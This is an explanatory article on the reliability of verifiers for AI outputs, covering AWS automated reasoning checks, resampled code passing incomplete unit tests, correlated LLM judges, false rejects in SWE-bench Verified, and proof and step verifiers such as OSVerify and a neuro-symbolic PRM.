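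ARc, a research system whose developers include Byron Cook, head of AWS's Automated Reasoning Group, works in a similar way. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports that ARc's soundness exceeds 99%. Soundness here is a measured rate, because a system that relies on a language model to translate sentences cannot be sound in the strict sense.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy, and introduces tools for improving it. According to AWS's documentation, the service returns its findings but does not block wrong responses itself. The customer's software determines whether to show the response, rewrite it or ask the user for clarification.

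People inside and outside AWS have described similar limits. In ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*, Peter van der Putten of the software company Pegasystems called the checks useful for narrow subjects with known rules, but not for generative AI in general. In *AWS's Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*, Nihill (2026) reports Cook's view that people still decide what should count as true and that the method may work less well on ambiguous questions.

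In December 2026, AWS applied the same approach to AI agents' actions. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service that checks each call an agent makes to an outside tool and blocks those that break the customer's rules. According to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Amazon's Shawn Bice acknowledged that the service's proofs hold only for the rules and system the customer has specified and modelled.

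## Generated code accepted by incomplete tests

A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected output. When a language model writes code, developers can test each program and generate another until one passes. A wrong program can pass if it fails only on inputs that the tests leave out, and each further attempt is another chance to generate such a program.

### Why accepted programs do not become more reliable

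Suppose the model writes a right program with probability $p$ at each attempt, and the tests accept right programs at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. An attempt produces an accepted right program with probability $pt$ and an accepted wrong one with probability $(1-p)f$. Otherwise the tests reject the program, and the model tries again with the same probabilities. However many rejections come first, an accepted program is right with probability

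$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

If the tests accept every right program ($t = 1$) and 5% of wrong ones ($f = 0.05$), the share of accepted programs that are right depends on $p$, the share that were right before testing. It is 83% at $p = 0.2$, 29% at $p = 0.02$ and zero at $p = 0$. Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is right by $t/f$, here 20, so odds of 1 to 4 ($p = 0.2$) become 5 to 1, and odds of 1 to 49 ($p = 0.02$) become 20 to 49.

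The tests are equally strict in all three cases, and only the model's chance of success differs. That chance is likely to be low on unfamiliar tasks, so a developer who measures 83% on ordinary tasks may get 29% on unusual ones with no sign of a change. A sound verifier avoids this because with $f = 0$ the formula gives 100% for any $p$ above zero, which is why the Sudoku system needed no OOD detector. With incomplete tests, it is useful again to know whether a task is unfamiliar.

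More attempts do raise the chance of getting some answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability that a system returns a right program within $N$ attempts:

$$S_N = \frac{pt}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = pt + (1-p)f$$

The table applies this to the same tests:

| Chance of a right program | Attempts | Returns a right program | Returns a wrong program | Returns nothing |
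|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 20% | 4% | 76% |
| 20% | 10 | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 20% | 50 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| 2% | 1 | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| 2% | 10 | 15% | 36% | 49% |
| 2% | 50 | 28% | 69% | 3% |
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| 0% | 10 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 0% | 50 | 0% | 92% | 8% |

When the model cannot solve a task, the only right outcome is to return nothing, but each further attempt raises the chance that a wrong program passes the tests. Better tests make this chance grow more slowly, but it still grows. If the tests accept only 2% of wrong programs, the probability that at least one of 50 independent attempts passes is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%.

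### The HumanEval and MBPP experiments

The result comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks, with the original tests as the verifier. They then checked which accepted programs were correct using the much larger test suites of the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

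The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. For many models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's untested first attempts. These models cannot match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, however many programs they write.

The errors were often simple. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Another was supposed to sort number words but dropped the duplicates. Weak tests were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct.

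In these figures, a program counts as correct if it passes the extended tests and wrong if it fails them. If those tests also miss errors, accepted programs are wrong even more often than reported. But some tasks don't specify what to do in unusual cases, such as an empty list, so it is debatable whether a few of the programs counted as wrong really are.

Iyengar analysed the same programs and found a pattern that seems opposite, in which the share of wrong programs that pass the HumanEval tests rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Presumably a weak model's wrong programs tend to fail on nearly all inputs, while a strong model's fail only in rare cases. The two findings are compatible because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and their wrong programs pass 1.5%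 and 31% of the time. Then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

A false-accept rate therefore depends on both the test suite and the model, so developers have to measure it again when they change the model. For verifiers that give a score, adjusting the threshold can remove the effect. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted more wrong maths answers from the stronger of two Llama models. When Iyengar set the threshold so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted more wrong answers from the stronger model.

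### When another attempt does harm

A real workload mixes easy and hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and the model solves them 87% of the time. It solves the other 42% only 13% of the time. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. From these values, one can calculate what each attempt adds, as a share of all tasks:

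| Attempt | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of these that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38% |

The first attempt settles most easy tasks, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. If a right program earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $C$ points, another attempt is worthwhile only if the programs it adds are right with probability above $C/(1+C)$. Kalai and colleagues derived the same threshold for exam questions. The system should stop after two attempts if $C = 1$, stop after one if $C = 4$, and make no attempts if $C = 10$.

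In the experiments, the best limit at $C = 4$ was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison. The best limit was higher for some other models, especially when errors carried a small penalty, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They assumed that the attempts themselves carried no penalty, so the limit comes entirely from false accepts.

Other data show the same split between easy and hard tasks. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B solves problems in the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested. Using a second model helps less than one might hope because different models tend to fail on the same problems.

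### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

A developer could add a second test suite. If passing each suite multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 20, and the suites' errors are unrelated, passing both multiplies the odds by 400. Even at $p = 0.02$, 89% of accepted programs would then be correct. But if both suites accept the same wrong programs, the second adds nothing.

Iyengar measured how far errors are related for language models acting as judges of maths and science answers. Eight judges examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and at least six of the eight accepted a third of them. The study then compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls:

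| MATH-500 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 93.1% | 50.7% | 1.84 |
| Majority of nine | 95.5% | 53.4% | 1.79 |

Voting reinforces the majority verdict, so a wrong answer that most judges would accept becomes more likely to pass. It lowers the reliability of accepted answers whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Here the harm was negligible, but the eight extra calls didn't help either. When Iyengar calculated the cap separately for each problem, the average was about 72% with either one call or nine. On GPQA, a set of expert science questions, voting lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of right ones by 7%. With 64 attempts per question, the system then returned right answers 4.8 percentage points more often.

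Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about repetition. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, they prove that a judge only slightly better than chance can become reliable if it compares the same two answers many times and the majority verdict is used. If the judge prefers the right answer with probability $1/2 + \sigma$, the majority of $r$ comparisons is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$. For a judge that is right 60% of the time, 150 comparisons reduce this bound to 5%. But the theorem requires the comparisons to be independent and the judge to prefer the right answer more than half the time on every pair. A wrong answer that convinces most judges violates the second condition, and more comparisons then make a wrong verdict more likely.

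New information about the answers is more useful than repetition. Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave the judge more of the surrounding program to read while keeping the proposed code changes the same. The judge's advantage over chance rose from 4 to 9 percentage points, and it achieved 40% of the possible improvement, up from 24%.

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which a model has to change existing code and hidden tests check whether the change works. GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the problems with one attempt. With eight attempts, it produced at least one working change for 79.0%, and a selection procedure based on language-model judges, without access to the hidden tests, picked a working change for 76.4%. For most of the remaining 23.6% (21.0% of all problems), none of the eight changes worked, so a reliable system would have had to reject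 them all.

### Choosing how far to trust a verifier

How strict a verifier should be depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, is used to set the strictness from a pilot set of tasks whose answers people or complete tests have already marked right or wrong. It estimates how $p$, $t$ and $f$ vary between tasks and how strongly the verifier's repeated errors are related. It then predicts the success rate of each possible setup and selects the best.

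In one test, a language model estimated the probability that a change to SWE-bench code was correct. When the system had only one attempt, rejecting every change rated below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter removed working changes and there were no others to replace them. SPLIT varied the filter with the number of attempts, using none for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. On tasks outside the pilot, its success rate was on average 0.33 percentage points below that of the best choice in hindsight. The gap was 2.62 points with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 points with no filter.

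This measure counts an abstention and a wrong change as equally bad. A hospital or bank might well prefer the filter that lowered the success rate to 25.1% if it also removed many wrong changes.

SPLIT also needs a pilot that resembles the tasks it will be used on. On SWE-bench, all the forecasting methods tested made large errors when the pilot was small and contained only the oldest systems. Unfamiliar tasks cause the same problem, since the pilot provides no estimate of $p$ or $f$ for them. Even with a suitable pilot, averages can mislead. With one average $t$ and $f$ for all GPQA questions, SPLIT predicted that voting would add 10.0 points, about twice the measured 4.8, because the judges' accuracy varied with difficulty.

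### Tests that reject right programs

Incomplete tests are often too strict as well, for example when they require one exact wording for an error message that the task left open. Stroebl and colleagues consider such false rejects a smaller problem than false accepts, because the model can try again. Moderate rates of false rejection fit this view. If the tests reject half of the right programs, with $p = 0.2$ and $f = 0.05$, an accepted program is right 71% of the time instead of 83%. But if the tests reject every right program, $t$ is zero and the system can return only wrong ones. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether this happens in practice.

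An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 suggests that harmful false rejects are common on hard benchmarks. OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The rate is probably lower among the other 362, since OpenAI chose the 138 for their high failure rate.

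The audit also affects the other results on this benchmark. Iyengar counts 26 problems that none of 175 submitted systems solved, and some of these may be impossible to pass with a correct solution. GPT-5.4 nano failed all eight attempts on 21.0% of the problems, and some of those failures could have the same cause.

### More tests and fewer attempts

Adding tests is the most direct remedy. If new tests catch nine in ten of the wrong programs that used to pass, $f$ falls from 0.05 to 0.005. At $p = 0.02$, the chance that an accepted program is right then rises from 29% to 80%. On a task the model cannot solve, the chance of accepting a wrong program within 50 attempts falls from 92% to 22%.

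Someone has to write those tests, though, and any of them can be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP tasks because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was a comparison in the extended tests that crashed on very large numbers. Language models can write tests with less human effort, but a model that misunderstands a task may write a wrong program and a test that agrees with it. Stroebl and colleagues left the effect of such tests for later work.

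A limit on attempts is easy to introduce. With $f = 0.02$ and a task the model cannot solve, stopping after five attempts instead of 50 lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 64% to 10%. However, the limit also reduces the number of right answers on tasks the model can solve. On a task with $p = 0.2$, the system returns a right program 65% of the time within five attempts, compared with 93% if it can continue indefinitely. The limit helps because the system gives up more often on hard tasks. On any particular task, an accepted program is as reliable as it would be without the limit.

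Iyengar tested a policy for saving computation that stops working on a task once the verifier accepts a program and uses the saved attempts on unsolved tasks. This raised the success rate by 0.56 points in simulations based on programming-contest problems, where the tests rarely accepted wrong programs. With weaker tests, the policy would concentrate attempts on the tasks where an accepted program is least likely to be right.

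### Searching for errors and confirming them separately

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a two-step system for checking mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. First, a language model splits a proof into smaller and smaller parts and looks for possible errors in each. The second step classifies each proposed error separately as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if this step confirms even one serious error.

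Confirming a particular error may be easier than judging a whole proof. In a test with the open model gpt-oss-120b, the AUROC for telling right from wrong was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for individual proposed errors.

The next table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. All three methods used gpt-oss-120b. Voting combines many separate judgments of the whole proof.

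| Problems | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Research-level (FirstProof-Eval) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

The improvement is large, but on research problems 38% of invalid proofs still pass. If only 2% of proofs are valid, a human expert would read about 20 accepted proofs to find a valid one, compared with about 34 after voting. OSVerify therefore reduces the experts' work but does not replace it, as Nie and colleagues intended. It also requires many more model calls than a single judgment, and the 5% limit was observed on these benchmarks and may not hold for new problems.

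The same division could suit code well. A model could look for an input that might make a program fail. Running the program would then show what it does, but someone would still have to know the correct output.

### When the verifier has no verdict

VeriFin abstains when it cannot check an answer. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from August 2026 that instead passes steps it cannot check to a neural network.

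The system solves maths and science problems in steps, each applying one of 143 listed operations to known quantities. A symbolic verifier repeats the calculation and checks the result, its type and its physical units. Suppose the problem is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s. The correct step computes ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 joules. A step that computes the momentum instead, 2 × 3 = 6 kg·m/s, also passes because its arithmetic and units are correct, even though it doesn't solve the problem.

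A learned scorer has to catch such steps. Zi and colleagues trained it on right steps paired with wrong ones that pass the verifier. To make a wrong step, they swapped the formula or one of the quantities and had a program recalculate the result. During the search, the verifier first discards steps with faulty calculations, and the scorer ranks the rest. The verifier guarantees only that the calculations in the remaining steps are correct.

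The verifier returns "unverified" for some operations, such as a geometric insight. The scorer then evaluates the calculation as well as the choice of formula, and the guarantee does not cover that step. The table below shows how often steps were unverified and how many problems the system solved. The comparison system uses an ordinary learned scorer.

| Problems | Solved, with verifier and fallback | Solved, ordinary scorer | Steps without a verdict |
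|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra and calculus (MATH500) | 89.6% | 85.1% | 4.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 26.1% |
| Geometry (MATH500) | 71.5% | 68.3% | 38.5% |

The fallback seems to help accuracy, but the evidence is modest. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the difference there is two problems. Some results also differ by about a percentage point between the paper's text and its tables.

The effect on the guarantee is much larger, because a calculation is fully checked only if the verifier checked every step. If unchecked steps occur independently, this holds for 81% of five-step solutions in algebra and calculus, 22% of those for AIME and 9% of those in geometry. Even then, the starting values may be wrong, because a small language model reads them from the question. It read all of them correctly in 95.2% of cases.

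When the system cannot express a problem in its list of operations, its last resort is to write a free-text solution and try to translate it. If the translation fails, the system keeps the unverified solution and returns it when no verified one is available. Users are therefore most likely to get an unchecked answer on the problems that fit the system least well.

A fallback of this kind brings back the cap on reliability. Suppose a sound verifier gives no verdict on 20% of answers, and a learned scorer accepts a quarter of the wrong ones among them. Together they accept 5% of wrong answers, the same as the incomplete tests at the start. At $p = 0.02$, an accepted answer is again right only 29% of the time, assuming both accept every right answer. A real scorer may accept more than a quarter of the wrong answers. On OmniMATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, Zi and colleagues' scorer without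 the verifier gave the right result for only 48.5% of solutions that contained an error.

On unfamiliar problems, the share without a verdict is likely to rise while $p$ falls. If it rises to 60%, the combined system accepts 15% of wrong answers, and at $p = 0.02$, 12% of accepted answers are right. Returning "no verdict" to the user would preserve the verifier's guarantee but leave 60% of these problems unanswered. A developer can still show answers without a verdict, as long as the program labels them as unchecked.
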